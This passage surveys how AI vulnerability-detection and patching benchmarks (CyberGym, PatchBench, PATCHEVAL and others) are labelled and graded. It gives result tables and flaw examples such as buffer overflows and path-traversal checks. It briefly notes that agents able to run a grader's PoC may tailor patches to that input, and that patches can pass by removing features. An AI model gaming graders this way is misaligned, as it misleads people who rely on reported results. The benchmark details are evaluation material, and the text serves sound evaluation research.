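If an input triggers a fault in the labelled function, the function has a defect. If no tested input does, the function may still have one. The tests may never have reached the dangerous line, or may have reached it only with harmless values. The sanitizer may not detect that kind of flaw, or the agent may have stopped too early.

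Zhang and Chen give examples of tests that could have made vulnerable code look safe. One BigVul entry contains only 23 lines of a 129-line function. Those lines run without a problem, but the bad memory access is in the missing part. In two other cases, the tests called the right function but never ran the code the fix had changed.

The agent therefore can't change a label to "not vulnerable" just because its attacks failed. It needs evidence for each of these points:

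- The test ran, and its complete logs are available.
- The labelled function ran.
- The input targeted the suspected flaw.
- The detection method could have revealed that flaw.
- The record shows which inputs the agent tried and why it stopped.
- The test used the complete original function.
- The disputed lines ran.

The agent must also use the source code to explain why the function isn't at fault, for instance because an existing check handles the dangerous input. If any of this is missing, the label stays undecided.

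Even these requirements don't rule out mistakes. In one DiverseVul case, the agent changed the label to "not vulnerable", but the reviewers found an overflow in both the old and the "fixed" version. A corrected label also applies only to the flaw the agent tested for, so the function could still contain a different one.

Zhang and Chen leave the undecided functions out of their corrected datasets. This is better than guessing, but it probably makes the remaining flaws less representative, because flaws that are hard to trigger are more likely to be undecided. DiverseVul would lose about a third of its "vulnerable" functions this way. Human experts could be most useful in examining these cases, since the automatic method failed on them.

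### Do the people need to be security experts?

There is little direct evidence on whether ordinary developers or students could label vulnerabilities as well as experts. The audits all used researchers with security experience and had no comparison group.

The closest evidence is an industry experiment in *Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities* (Baca, Petersen and colleagues, 2009), in which developers judged warnings from a tool that searches code for possible flaws without running it. Average developers did not correctly identify the security warnings, and only those with specific kinds of experience did better than chance. Experience with such tools more than doubled the number of correct answers, and experience with both the tools and security almost tripled it.

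Research on code review also suggests that general programming experience isn't enough to identify vulnerable code. Çalikli and Bacchelli cite earlier findings that developers often miss even common, easily detected vulnerabilities. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* found that the 124 freelance developers in its experiment paid attention to security only intermittently.

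However, labelling is easier than these tasks in one important way, because a labeller usually has a fixing commit and often a description of the flaw, while a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong. A competent programmer could probably tell that the three zstd functions with new debugging messages weren't the problem. Deciding whether a bug has security consequences, or which of two functions is responsible, probably takes more expertise. An experiment could test this by giving experts and ordinary developers the same commits and CVE reports.

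Some benchmark builders already combine programmers, software and experts. For *VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026), an author with nine years of programming experience and an AI agent each searched for the commits that first introduced 100 known vulnerabilities. They chose the same commit in 71 cases. Their kappa was also 0.71, because two raters choosing one commit from a long history would rarely agree by chance. A second person settled the other 29 cases, and a security engineer with 16 years of experience then checked 11 randomly chosen results and found no errors.

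This is a sensible way to save expert time, but a sample of 11 is too small to show that the labels are accurate. If one label in five were wrong, the engineer would still have had about a 9% chance of finding no errors. The engineer's time might have been more useful on the 29 disputed cases, where mistakes were most likely.

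## Can claims to have found a vulnerability be graded automatically?

Comparing a model's answer with a label takes one line of code, but even if the label is correct, a lucky guess or a correct answer given for the wrong reason can get full credit. Asking for a CWE number makes lucky guesses less likely but still possible, since "out-of-bounds write" is an obvious guess for a C function that copies text into a buffer.

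Researchers have tried to get better evidence by grading the model's explanation, checking which code it cites, or requiring an input that triggers the flaw.

### Grading the explanation

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced SecLLMHolmes, an early attempt to grade explanations, using 228 pieces of code. The models tested are long out of date, but one answer shows why the explanation matters. The answer was about a C function that copied a user's text into a 129-byte buffer and replaced special characters with longer codes. The function reserved four bytes per character, but "&" becomes `&amp;`, which takes five. It accepted up to 31 characters, so an attacker could send 31 ampersands and write over 150 bytes into the buffer.

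One model correctly called a code sample vulnerable but wrongly explained that the code didn't check the length of the input. A developer who followed that explanation would have left the real mistake in place. Another model, given a different sample, noticed that a filter let dangerous characters through but concluded that the code was safe.

To grade explanations, three security experts wrote reference explanations for 48 of the samples, and one of them wrote the other 180. GPT-4 summarised each model's explanation in about 100 words, and the grader compared the summary with the reference in three ways:

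- The ROUGE score for shared words and phrases had to exceed 0.34.
- The similarity between numerical representations of the two texts had to exceed 0.84.
- GPT-4 had to answer "yes" when asked whether the two explanations agreed.

An explanation counted as correct if it passed at least two of three tests, which were GPT-4's judgement and two text comparisons. GPT-4's judgement was right for 48 of the 50 pairs of explanations that the researchers checked by hand, so the majority vote may have made the grader worse. For example, the two text comparisons could override GPT-4 and match "the code checks the length" with "the code never checks the length", because the sentences share most of their words.

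Models could also raise their explanation score by explaining fewer verdicts, because the score left out correct verdicts that came without an explanation. With one prompt, a Google model gave 24 correct verdicts and explained 15 of them, 14 correctly. It scored 93% (14 of 15), although only 58% of its correct verdicts (14 of 24) had a correct explanation.

### Checking which code the model cites

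A model that remembers a CVE can give the right verdict, and perhaps a good explanation, without reading the code. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores whether an agent retrieved the code that its conclusion depends on. In each of the 111 tasks, the agent receives a commit that introduced a vulnerability and the repository as it was at the time, but no CVE number or description. It explores the repository, gives a verdict, and cites the supporting lines.

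Li and colleagues marked 464 blocks of relevant code, usually whole functions. Some contain the flaw, while others show where it does harm, how an attacker can reach it, or what definitions it depends on. They score the lines of code that the agent opened and, separately, the lines it cited. For each set, precision is the share of its lines that lie in the marked blocks, and recall is the share of the blocks' lines that it includes.

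| Model | Relevant lines opened | Relevant lines cited | F1 of citations | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 36% | 0.37 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 34% | 0.36 | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 36% | 0.35 | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91% | 32% | 0.35 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 14% | 0.20 | 75% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86% | 13% | 0.16 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 9% | 0.10 | 17% |

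Every model opened most of the relevant code but cited much less of it. Li and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding evidence than at selecting it. Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring. The marked blocks average 29 lines, so an agent that cites only the three lines that matter in a block gets a recall of about 10%. A stricter measure avoids this problem by counting only the lines that developers later changed to fix the flaw. On that measure, GPT-5.5 opened 77% of the lines and cited 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 85% and cited 24%. The gap is smaller for GPT-5.5 but still large for both.

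All 111 commits introduce a vulnerability, so a program that always answered "yes" would get every verdict right. The citation scores don't have this weakness, but they depend on the answer key. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the key's list of relevant blocks for a human annotator to review. These two models also have the highest citation scores, possibly in part because the key reflects their own selections.

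The key seems to contain useful evidence. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27% of attempts when it was given only the change, and in 75% when it was also given the marked code. But an agent might support the same conclusion with other code, such as another route by which an attacker can reach the flaw, and the grader would count those lines as irrelevant.

### Running an input

A working proof-of-concept (PoC) input shows that a flaw exists, however the agent explains it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) grades agents this way on 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, nearly all written in C or C++. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs open-source programs on random inputs and saves the inputs that crash them. For each flaw, the researchers searched the project's history for the first commit that stopped the saved input from causing a crash. GPT-4.1 then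 rewrote that commit's message as a description of the flaw.

In the main setting, the agent receives this description, typically about 24 words long, and a codebase with a median of 387,491 lines. It can test inputs on the vulnerable version but never sees the fixed one. Let *V*(*p*) be 1 if input *p* crashes the vulnerable version and 0 if it doesn't, and let *F*(*p*) be the same for the fixed version. CyberGym's differential check then gives the task a score of

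*S*(*p*) = *V*(*p*) × (1 − *F*(*p*)).

The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

This rule prevents most but not all lucky guesses. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, ran twelve configurations of small models on ten CyberGym tasks. In two tasks, the saved OSS-Fuzz input is an empty file, and almost any input passes. The agents solved these two in 68 of 72 runs.

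The rule can also fail agents that understand the flaw. In a task on the image program GraphicsMagick, the agent identified the right function and the missing check in nearly every run. The input had to be an image file starting with the byte 8A, but in 13 of 36 runs the agent never submitted such a file. All 13 runs failed because the program rejected the files before reaching the vulnerable code. In one of them, the agent submitted 243 different files, all with the same wrong first byte. Failing these runs is fair if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether agents can reproduce flaws, but the score understates how well agents detect flaws because it gives no credit for a correct diagnosis.

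### Which flaw did the input trigger?

Wang and colleagues write that a passing input "accurately reproduces the specific vulnerability that the patch addresses". This is true only if the unpatched and patched versions differ in no other flaw that the input could trigger. Ding and Wu audited all 1,507 tasks in November 2026 and found that this condition often can't be assumed.

Ding and Wu defined the target of each task as the defect behind the crash in its original report, then checked whether the description, the patch and the two versions matched that target. A language model, deepseek-flash, examined every task twice without seeing its earlier answer. Its two answers agreed on 1,400 tasks. Two experts independently examined the other 107, and a third decided where they disagreed. Ding and Wu judged the materials inconsistent in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%).

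| Problem | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The fixed version still contains part of the target flaw | 178 |
| The description also fits another flaw, which the fixed version still contains | 27 |
| The description and patch both point to a different flaw | 110 |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 |
| Only the patch is wrong | 9 |

The last problem doesn't affect scores in the main setting, because neither the agent nor the grader uses the patch there.

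Ding and Wu then checked what the inputs from one complete run had triggered. The agent was GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI, working in Claude Code. It had one attempt of up to four hours per task and no web tools, and only its final input counted. They checked each input that crashed the vulnerable version in up to three steps:

1. If the crash produced no valid sanitizer report, they recorded the evidence as insufficient.
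2. If the input had passed, and its report showed the same type of crash and the same three innermost project functions as the original report, they counted it as hitting the target.
3. Otherwise, deepseek-flash read both reports and the source code and judged whether the two crashes had the same cause.

The HarfBuzz task from the first section, where the input crashed the wrong parser, shows why the third step is needed. The target was a buffer overflow in the code that reads a font table called "mort", but GLM-5.3 submitted a font without that table.

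Between the two versions, the developers had also repaired the second flaw, which the font triggered. So *V*(*p*) = 1, *F*(*p*) = 0 and *S*(*p*) = 1, even though the reference patch doesn't touch the parser that crashed. To exclude such passes, Ding and Wu multiply *S*(*p*) by *H*(*p*), which is 1 only if the input triggers the target. Here *H*(*p*) = 0, so the stricter score is 0.

| Result of the final input | Tasks | Target | Another defect | Insufficient evidence |
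|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed only the vulnerable version (pass) | 1,286 | 1,187 | 89 | 10 |
| Crashed both versions (fail) | 149 | 20 | 124 | 5 |
| No crash in the vulnerable version, or no input (fail) | 72 | – | – | – |

Under CyberGym's rule, GLM-5.3 solved 1,286 tasks, or 85.3%. Its score falls to 78.8% if only the 1,187 inputs judged to hit the target are counted. Ten of the 99 excluded inputs were left out because the evidence was insufficient, so some of those ten may have been correct.

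The lower score may not be the fairer one. In the tasks whose description and patch point to a different flaw, 28 of the 70 passing inputs triggered something other than the target. The agent never saw the original crash report and may have done what the description asked, in which case giving it no credit would penalize it for the benchmark's mistake. But correcting the descriptions would not solve the whole problem, because 39 of the 1,052 passing inputs in the tasks with no inconsistency also triggered a defect other than the target.

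A benchmark could prevent cases like HarfBuzz by applying only the reference patch to the vulnerable version to make the fixed one. The second flaw would then remain in both versions, and the agent's font would crash both. This would not help if the patch repairs several flaws or repairs the target flaw incompletely.

### When a correct input fails

An incomplete fix causes the opposite error. Rawspeed, a library that decodes photographs from digital cameras, had a flaw that let it read past the end of a row of pixels. The developers added the missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but not to the code for green ones, which makes the same calculation. GLM-5.3's input crashed the vulnerable version at the location given in the original report. The input was marked as a failure because it also crashed the fixed version, in a way that fits the unrepaired green branch.

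In other tasks, the result can depend on an arbitrary choice by the agent. The developers of htslib, a library for genetic data, added a check that rejects negative positions. But the code subtracts one from the position before it reads the array, so position 0 passes the check and the code reads element −1. An agent fails if its input produces position 0, because that input crashes the code both before and after the fix, while an agent that uses a negative position can pass, although both have found the same mistake.

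GLM-5.3's run suggests that correct inputs fail less often than wrong ones pass. Ding and Wu judged that 20 of the 149 inputs that crashed both versions hit the target in the vulnerable version. Some of these 20 may have crashed the fixed version for an unrelated reason. If all 20 counted as successes, the score would be 80.1%, still below the official 85.3%.

Wang and colleagues had already looked for incomplete fixes by checking which of their agents' inputs crashed the fixed versions. They found 18 and replaced the affected versions. Ding and Wu found signs of incomplete fixes in 217 tasks, including 39 where the description and patch were also wrong. They found more partly because they read the code of every task instead of waiting for an agent to trigger the remaining flaw, but they ran inputs to confirm only some of these cases.

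The audit's main weakness is its reliance on a language model. Both rounds used the same model and instructions, so they could easily make the same mistake. Human reviewers checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the rounds agreed, without seeing the model's answers, and changed the answers for two. Both were among the 25 sampled tasks where the model had reported that the fixed version still contained a flaw, so that category may contain more false alarms. The reviewers found no errors in the 40 sampled tasks that the model had labeled consistent, but with a sample that small, up to about 7.5% of all tasks with that label could still be wrong.

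The judgements about what each input triggered are less certain, because no human reviewers independently checked them. Two different defects can crash in the same three functions, and the second step then counts a wrong input as correct. The model may also treat two symptoms of one defect as two defects. The HarfBuzz case shows that CyberGym's rule can accept the wrong flaw, but the figure of 89 is only an estimate. It also comes from one run of one model, so we don't know whether the errors would change how models rank.

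### Flaws that don't crash

Sanitizers detect memory errors and some other kinds of undefined behaviour, but they don't detect a web application showing one customer another customer's invoices, because the application is running normally. Grading such a flaw by execution requires a custom check, such as whether the agent obtained a secret that the application should have protected. These checks take work to write and are easy to get wrong, as with the CVE-Bench grader that accepted the word SLEEP anywhere in a query.

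*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades the path an attack takes through the code, without executing it. An agent must name an entry point, where an attacker's data comes in, and a critical operation, where it does harm. In an Open WebUI flaw, for example, text written by a user passes through several components and ends up in a web page without being made safe. A finding counts if both locations are in the right files and within five lines of the reference. Two reviewers checked each of the 408 reference paths, and a third settled disagreements.

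This method works for any kind of flaw that has an entry point and a critical operation, but it loses the main advantage of execution, which is that the agent has to prove its claim. It also needs a complete list of paths, because an agent gets no credit for a valid path that isn't listed. The benchmark's main task measures only how many reference paths the agent finds, so extra wrong answers don't lower its score. Even so, the best of nine combinations of model and harness found a correct path for only seven of the 31 advisories with the longest paths, although the agents had received each advisory's title and description.

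### False alarms and unlisted flaws

CyberGym has no penalty for false alarms either. It credits a claim only if the agent supplies a working input, which is stricter than most grading of verdicts. But every task contains a flaw, and the agent can test as many inputs as its budget allows before choosing one. The score therefore can't measure how often an agent would report a problem in sound code, which matters a lot to the maintainers who have to read its reports.

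CyberGym scored some inputs as failures because they revealed a flaw that wasn't in the answer key. During their evaluation, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed the fixed versions of programs, and 35 of these also crashed the latest versions. Manual analysis traced the 35 to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. Finding one of these vulnerabilities is arguably more useful than reproducing a flaw that developers have already repaired.

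Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, give credit for such finds. Their benchmark, published in June 2026, contains 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. The agent receives the code and the tools to build it, but no description of the flaw. It has to find a vulnerability, write an input that triggers it, and repair it. The grader then checks four things in order:

1. The agent's input crashes the original program.
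2. The same input no longer crashes the program after the agent's patch.
3. The patched program passes the developers' tests.
4. The patch also stops the crash from the original OSS-Fuzz input.

An agent succeeds if it passes the first three checks, whichever flaw it found. The fourth check doesn't count toward success, but tests whether the agent found and repaired the flaw the task was built around. The table shows the share of tasks that passed each check and all the earlier ones. Each task had a limit of 90 minutes and $10.

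| Model | Triggered a crash (check 1) | Repaired it, tests pass (check 3) | Repaired the intended flaw (check 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 percentage points if any flaw counts, but by less than two points if only the intended flaw counts. Counting any flaw seems closer to real auditing, where nobody knows in advance which flaws exist, but it also lets an agent choose the easiest flaw in an old version of a program, which may contain many. The fourth check is harder to pass by choosing an easy flaw, but it measures discovery imperfectly because it penalises an agent that finds the intended flaw and repairs it badly.

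Both measures also give an agent that finds one flaw the same score as one that finds ten. Counting crashes would not fix this, because many inputs can trigger the same flaw. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 search the current versions of 431 projects, and it triggered 56 crashes. The researchers had to examine the crashes by hand to determine that they came from 22 distinct new vulnerabilities.

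## Can patches be graded automatically?

One crashing input is enough to show that a program has a vulnerability. A patch is harder to check, because it has to stop every input that reaches the flaw and keep the program working properly on all the others. No grader can run all of those inputs, so graders use substitutes for a full check. The table lists the common ones, roughly from weakest to strongest. Many benchmarks combine several.

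| Grader | What a patch must do to pass | What the grader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | Resemble the reference patch | Whether the patch works at all |
| One PoC | Stop the known input | Other inputs that reach the flaw, and lost features |
| Project tests | Pass the developers' own tests | Behaviour that nobody wrote a test for |
| More attack inputs | Stop many variants of the PoC | Variants that nobody found, and lost features |
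| Behaviour comparison | Match the output of the correctly patched program on harmless inputs | Changes that the chosen inputs don't reach |
| Expert review | Convince a specialist who reads the code | Whatever the specialist overlooks |

### Comparing the text of two patches

The array function from the first section shows how misleading similarity metrics such as VulnLLMEval's ROUGE-L and CodeBLEU can be. Its reference patch is:

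```c
    if (index >= 0 && index < len) {
```

A model that writes `index > 0` differs from the reference by one character and gets a very high similarity score, but the function can no longer return the first element of the array. Another model might leave the original line unchanged and insert `if (index < 0) return -1;` above it. That patch is correct but shares less text with the reference. Exact matching is stricter still and rejects every correct patch that isn't identical to the reference.

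Some researchers use a language model to grade patches because it can recognize a correct patch that is written differently from the reference patch. *PATCHEVAL* tested this method on 230 vulnerabilities whose patched code could also be run. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared patches from three models with the reference patches, and their verdicts matched the results of running the code 76% to 81% of the time. *PATCHEVAL* considers this good enough for a cheap, approximate evaluation.

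That seems too generous. The three models repaired only 43 to 52 of the 230 vulnerabilities, so a judge that rejected every patch would have agreed with the tests 77% to 81% of the time. The published figures also imply that when GPT-4.1 judged its own patches, about half of the 32 it accepted failed the tests. In one case, a judge approved a patch for Grafana, a data display program, because the patch built a database connection more safely. But the patch used a package without importing it, so the program didn't compile.

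### Replaying one PoC

VulnRepairEval, by Wang and colleagues, runs the published exploit in two isolated environments that differ only in the model's patch. A patch passes only if the exploit works without it and fails with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12 models tested in 2025, repaired 5 of the 23 vulnerabilities. Some models failed for reasons unrelated to the check. DeepSeek V3 reported no vulnerability in 87% of cases, and GPT models often wrote relevant changes in a format that the software couldn't apply.

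This criterion includes no functional tests, so a patch that deletes the vulnerable feature can pass. It would also accept many incomplete fixes. Wang and colleagues give the example of PyYAML, a Python library for reading structured text files, whose developers fixed one vulnerability incompletely and had to publish a second CVE for what remained. The first fix presumably stopped the exploit it was written for, in which case VulnRepairEval would have counted it as a success.

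An exploit can also fail because the patched program no longer starts. To avoid rewarding this, *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: the PoC reproduces the vulnerability, the patch blocks it, or the run is inconclusive, for instance because of a failed build or a timeout. Inconclusive runs earn no credit.

Even when the program runs properly, blocking the PoC may leave the underlying mistake in place. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a lightweight version of the Ruby programming language. A compiler first translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine then executes them. The two have to agree on how to pass arguments to a function:

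- With 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts each argument in its own slot.
- With 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single slot.

The mistake is in how the compiler handles assignments where a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two extra places. The compiler should start packing arguments into an array when there are 13 ordinary ones, which makes 15 in total, but it starts at 14. With exactly 13, it leaves the arguments unpacked, while the virtual machine counts 15 and assumes they are packed. The virtual machine then treats an ordinary value as the address of an array and reads memory that it shouldn't.

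The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, at the point where the program had crashed, so that the virtual machine unpacks the first argument only if that argument is an array. The PoC no longer causes a crash, but the compiler still produces the wrong instructions. The virtual machine reads arguments in several other places that the agent didn't protect, so a similar assignment to part of an array still causes an out-of-bounds read. And if the first argument is an array, the virtual machine unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list, and the program continues with the wrong arguments without reporting an error.

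Agents often patch the place where the program crashed. In the 92 SEC-bench tasks whose official fix is outside the crash stack, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the stack and still passed 64% of the time. Some of those patches may be good alternative fixes, but running one PoC can't show which.

### Adding the project's own tests

Tests that the developers wrote can catch patches that break the program. *PATCHEVAL* uses them alongside PoCs for its 230 vulnerabilities from Go, JavaScript and Python projects. For these functional tests, the researchers looked for existing ones that exercise the code near the fix. The PoCs are also tests, which fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one. The researchers got 192 of the PoCs working from public material, often tests that developers had added with the fix, and wrote the other 38 from scratch. They allowed two hours for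 each attempt, which is why more than three quarters of the 1,000 vulnerabilities in the full dataset have no PoC.

The best system in 2025, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked 61 of the PoCs, and 53 of those patches also passed the functional tests. DeepSeek-V3 blocked 53 PoCs, and 41 of those patches passed. DeepSeek-R1 blocked fewer PoCs than DeepSeek-V3, but fewer of its patches failed the functional tests, leaving 44 that passed both checks. Grading with the PoCs alone would therefore have wrongly ranked DeepSeek-V3 above DeepSeek-R1.

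These tests cover only what somebody thought to check. In a large project, thousands of tests may pass without running the lines the patch changed. *PATCHEVAL* reviewed its tests to make sure they exercised the relevant code, but acknowledges that a patch could still pass without repairing the vulnerability.

### Trying more attacks

PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, uses fuzzing, the automated testing behind OSS-Fuzz, to find further inputs that trigger the same flaw. The fuzzing runs in two ten-minute stages. The first starts from the original PoC and searches for inputs that follow the same path through the program before diverging. The second uses a general-purpose fuzzer to explore the program more widely. The first stage found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for the second.

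The grader keeps inputs that cause the reported crash in the vulnerable version but not in the version with the reference patch. An agent's patch has to handle all of them without a sanitizer error. It may either reject an input or process it safely, even if the reference patch does the other.

The three best agents each stopped the original PoC in more than 97% of the 213 tasks, but they stopped all the crashing inputs in only 76% to 82%. In a task on RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before the program wrote past the array's end. Other inputs carried the same bad values to different arrays, which still overflowed.

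This method depends on sanitizers, so it doesn't work for flaws that cause no crash. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a flaw of that kind in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the intended directory. In 2016, the developers added a check that the full path of each file starts with the path of that directory:

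| | Path |
|---|---|
| Intended directory | `/tmp/x/target` |
| File the check should reject | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` |

The second path starts with the same characters as the first, so the check accepts it even though the file is in a different directory. The developers corrected this more than nine years later by comparing against the directory's path followed by a slash. A test that only replayed the original attack would have accepted the 2016 fix.

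P2Patch is a repair system that searches for such gaps by setting two agents against each other:

1. An attacking agent writes a PoC for the reported flaw.
2. A patching agent changes the program until the PoC fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different input that exploits the same flaw in the patched program.
4. If it finds one, the patching agent has to block that as well, and the attacker tries again, for up to four rounds.

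A separate program runs every PoC and determines the outcome. It also reverses any changes the attacking agent makes to weaken the program being tested and any changes the patching agent makes to the PoCs.

In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had blocked its original PoC. This is an upper limit on how often it found a different attack, because the program rejected exact repeats but couldn't detect the old PoC in another encoding. Both agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The rate might be different with a stronger model, which would leave fewer gaps when patching but find more of them when attacking.

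This kind of search is awkward as a grader because its results depend on the attacker. Two equally good patches could get different results because the attacker was luckier with one of them, and scores would fall whenever someone used a stronger attacker. Iranmanesh and colleagues avoid this by scoring the final patches with a fixed set of PoCs, which they wrote by hand and kept hidden from both agents. Hiding them matters because an agent that can run the grader's PoC while it works may tailor its patch to that one input. The set includes 324 PoCs that the official fixes block. Averaged over the 101 vulnerabilities, patches from a single attempt blocked 78.1% of these, and patches from the full process blocked 84.7%.

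### Comparing behaviour on harmless inputs

Testing a patch against more attacks can't show that it has removed a useful feature. In a task on nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, the AIxCC system Buttercup stopped an overflow by deleting all the code that extracts information about encrypted connections. That patch would pass a test with any number of attacks on the deleted code.

PatchBench therefore also collects inputs that cause no sanitizer error in either the vulnerable version or the version with the reference patch. It uses them in two checks and adds the project's tests as a third:

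- The agent's version must not produce a sanitizer error on any harmless input.
- Its output must be the same as that of the version with the reference patch.
- It must pass every project test that the reference version passes.

For the second check, the researchers modified the test programs to record the software's output, such as decoded values or new files. They ran the reference version three times and discarded any input whose output changed between runs, because such differences would not be evidence about the patch. They compared against the reference version instead of the vulnerable one because a correct patch sometimes has to change the output. In mruby, for example, a correct patch has to change how some harmless programs pass their arguments.

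The table shows results for six of the 11 agents as a share of all 213 tasks. The last column includes only patches that stop every crashing input and pass all three behaviour checks.

| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Stops all crashing inputs | Passes the behaviour checks | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
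| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

Averaged over all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original PoC, but only 45.3% passed every check. A benchmark that used only one PoC would have overstated success by a factor of 1.83 and ranked the agents poorly. GPT-5 in OpenHands nearly matches the leaders at stopping the original PoC but ranks eighth at passing every check, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stopped far fewer PoCs.

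RoboDuck's results suggest that behaviour checks alone can't show whether a patch works. Its patches passed these checks more often than they stopped the original PoC, probably because a patch that does nothing leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

The output comparison was the hardest of the three behaviour checks to pass. On average, 75.5% of patches passed it, compared with 79.9% for the project tests and 95.7% for the check for new sanitizer errors. Many patches failed more than one check, so leaving out the output comparison would have raised the average success rate by only 8.1 percentage points. For example, in Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, a loop skipped some faces of a model without updating its counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed how many faces the library reported.

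The factor of 1.83 probably doesn't apply to other benchmarks. PatchBench leaves out flaws whose fix is on the crash stack, where a patch at the crash site is more likely to be right. SEC-bench consists mostly of such flaws, so better grading would probably lower its scores less.

PatchBench's grader still accepts some bad patches. Shen and colleagues reviewed the patches it had accepted from Codex and from Atlantis, the system that won AIxCC, and found that about 7% of each system's left part of the underlying flaw in place. Excluding these patches would reduce Codex's success rate from 59% to about 55%. They suggest tools that work out which inputs would reach the changed code, since a few minutes of fuzzing can easily miss those inputs.

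### Expert review

Zhang and colleagues measured how many bad patches get past simpler checks, using the 63 known vulnerabilities from the AIxCC final. They ran two coding agents outside the competition, an August 2025 version of Claude Code and a simple agent called MultiRetrieval, and gave each agent the PoC and the crash report. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program compiled, the PoC no longer worked, and the functional tests succeeded. Two experts then reviewed the patches.

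| Agent | Passed the automatic checks | Rejected by experts | Accepted by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

MultiRetrieval was ahead after the automatic checks and behind after the review, but both gaps are too small to show which agent is better. The evidence that automatic grading overstates success is much clearer. Claude Code would have been counted as repairing 84% of the vulnerabilities, but the experts accepted its patches for 52%.

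The experts rejected patches for several reasons. Some agents dealt with an infinite loop by adding an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions, which stopped the program from hanging but didn't correct the condition that should have ended the loop. A patch for libavif, an image library, gave pixels along edges the wrong colour, because converting their colours requires information from neighbouring pixels. A patch for Apache Commons Compress, which unpacks archives, replaced relative links between files with absolute ones, when it should only have checked where the links pointed. Another patch caused a memory leak by removing a command that frees memory.

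The systems that competed in AIxCC had very different success rates with their patches:

| Team | Patches counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |

These rates come from the competition's records and are hard to compare with each other or with the results for the two coding agents. The competition penalised wrong submissions, so teams had reason to withhold doubtful patches. Shellphish tested each patch with five minutes of fuzzing before submitting it and ended up with only 11. Theori and Fuzzing Brain lost most of their accuracy through bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems tended to use several PoCs, fuzzing after the patch, or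 a language model that reviewed the result. But even Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong.

Experts can also tell apart patches that automatic checks treat as equal. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, compared their repair agent, Kumushi, with Codex on 178 flaws in C and C++. The two were statistically indistinguishable on the original PoC, the project tests and further crashing inputs from fuzzing. For the 144 flaws on which both had produced a plausible patch, experts compared the patches without knowing which agent had written them. They preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and considered 37 pairs equally good. A difference that large would be unlikely if the agents were equally good. But preferring one patch doesn't mean the other is wrong, so the preferences don't show how many of either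 agent's patches were sound. The automatic checks didn't include a comparison of outputs, which might have revealed some of the difference.

In VADER, a benchmark of 174 expert-written cases, human reviewers score every answer on a ten-point rubric without knowing which model wrote it. Half the points are for the patch, and the rest are for the explanation, the classification of the flaw and the plan for testing the repair. The top score in 2025 was 54.6%.

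A rubric like this works for any language and any kind of flaw, and it needs no PoC. It can also give credit for a good diagnosis followed by a poor patch, while an automatic test would fail the whole answer. But the total score is hard to interpret. A score of 54.6% could mean that about half of the answers were perfect or that nearly all of them were mediocre, and a half-right patch may leave the program just as open to attack as before. The text and the results table in the VADER paper also disagree on some scores, so small differences between models deserve little attention.

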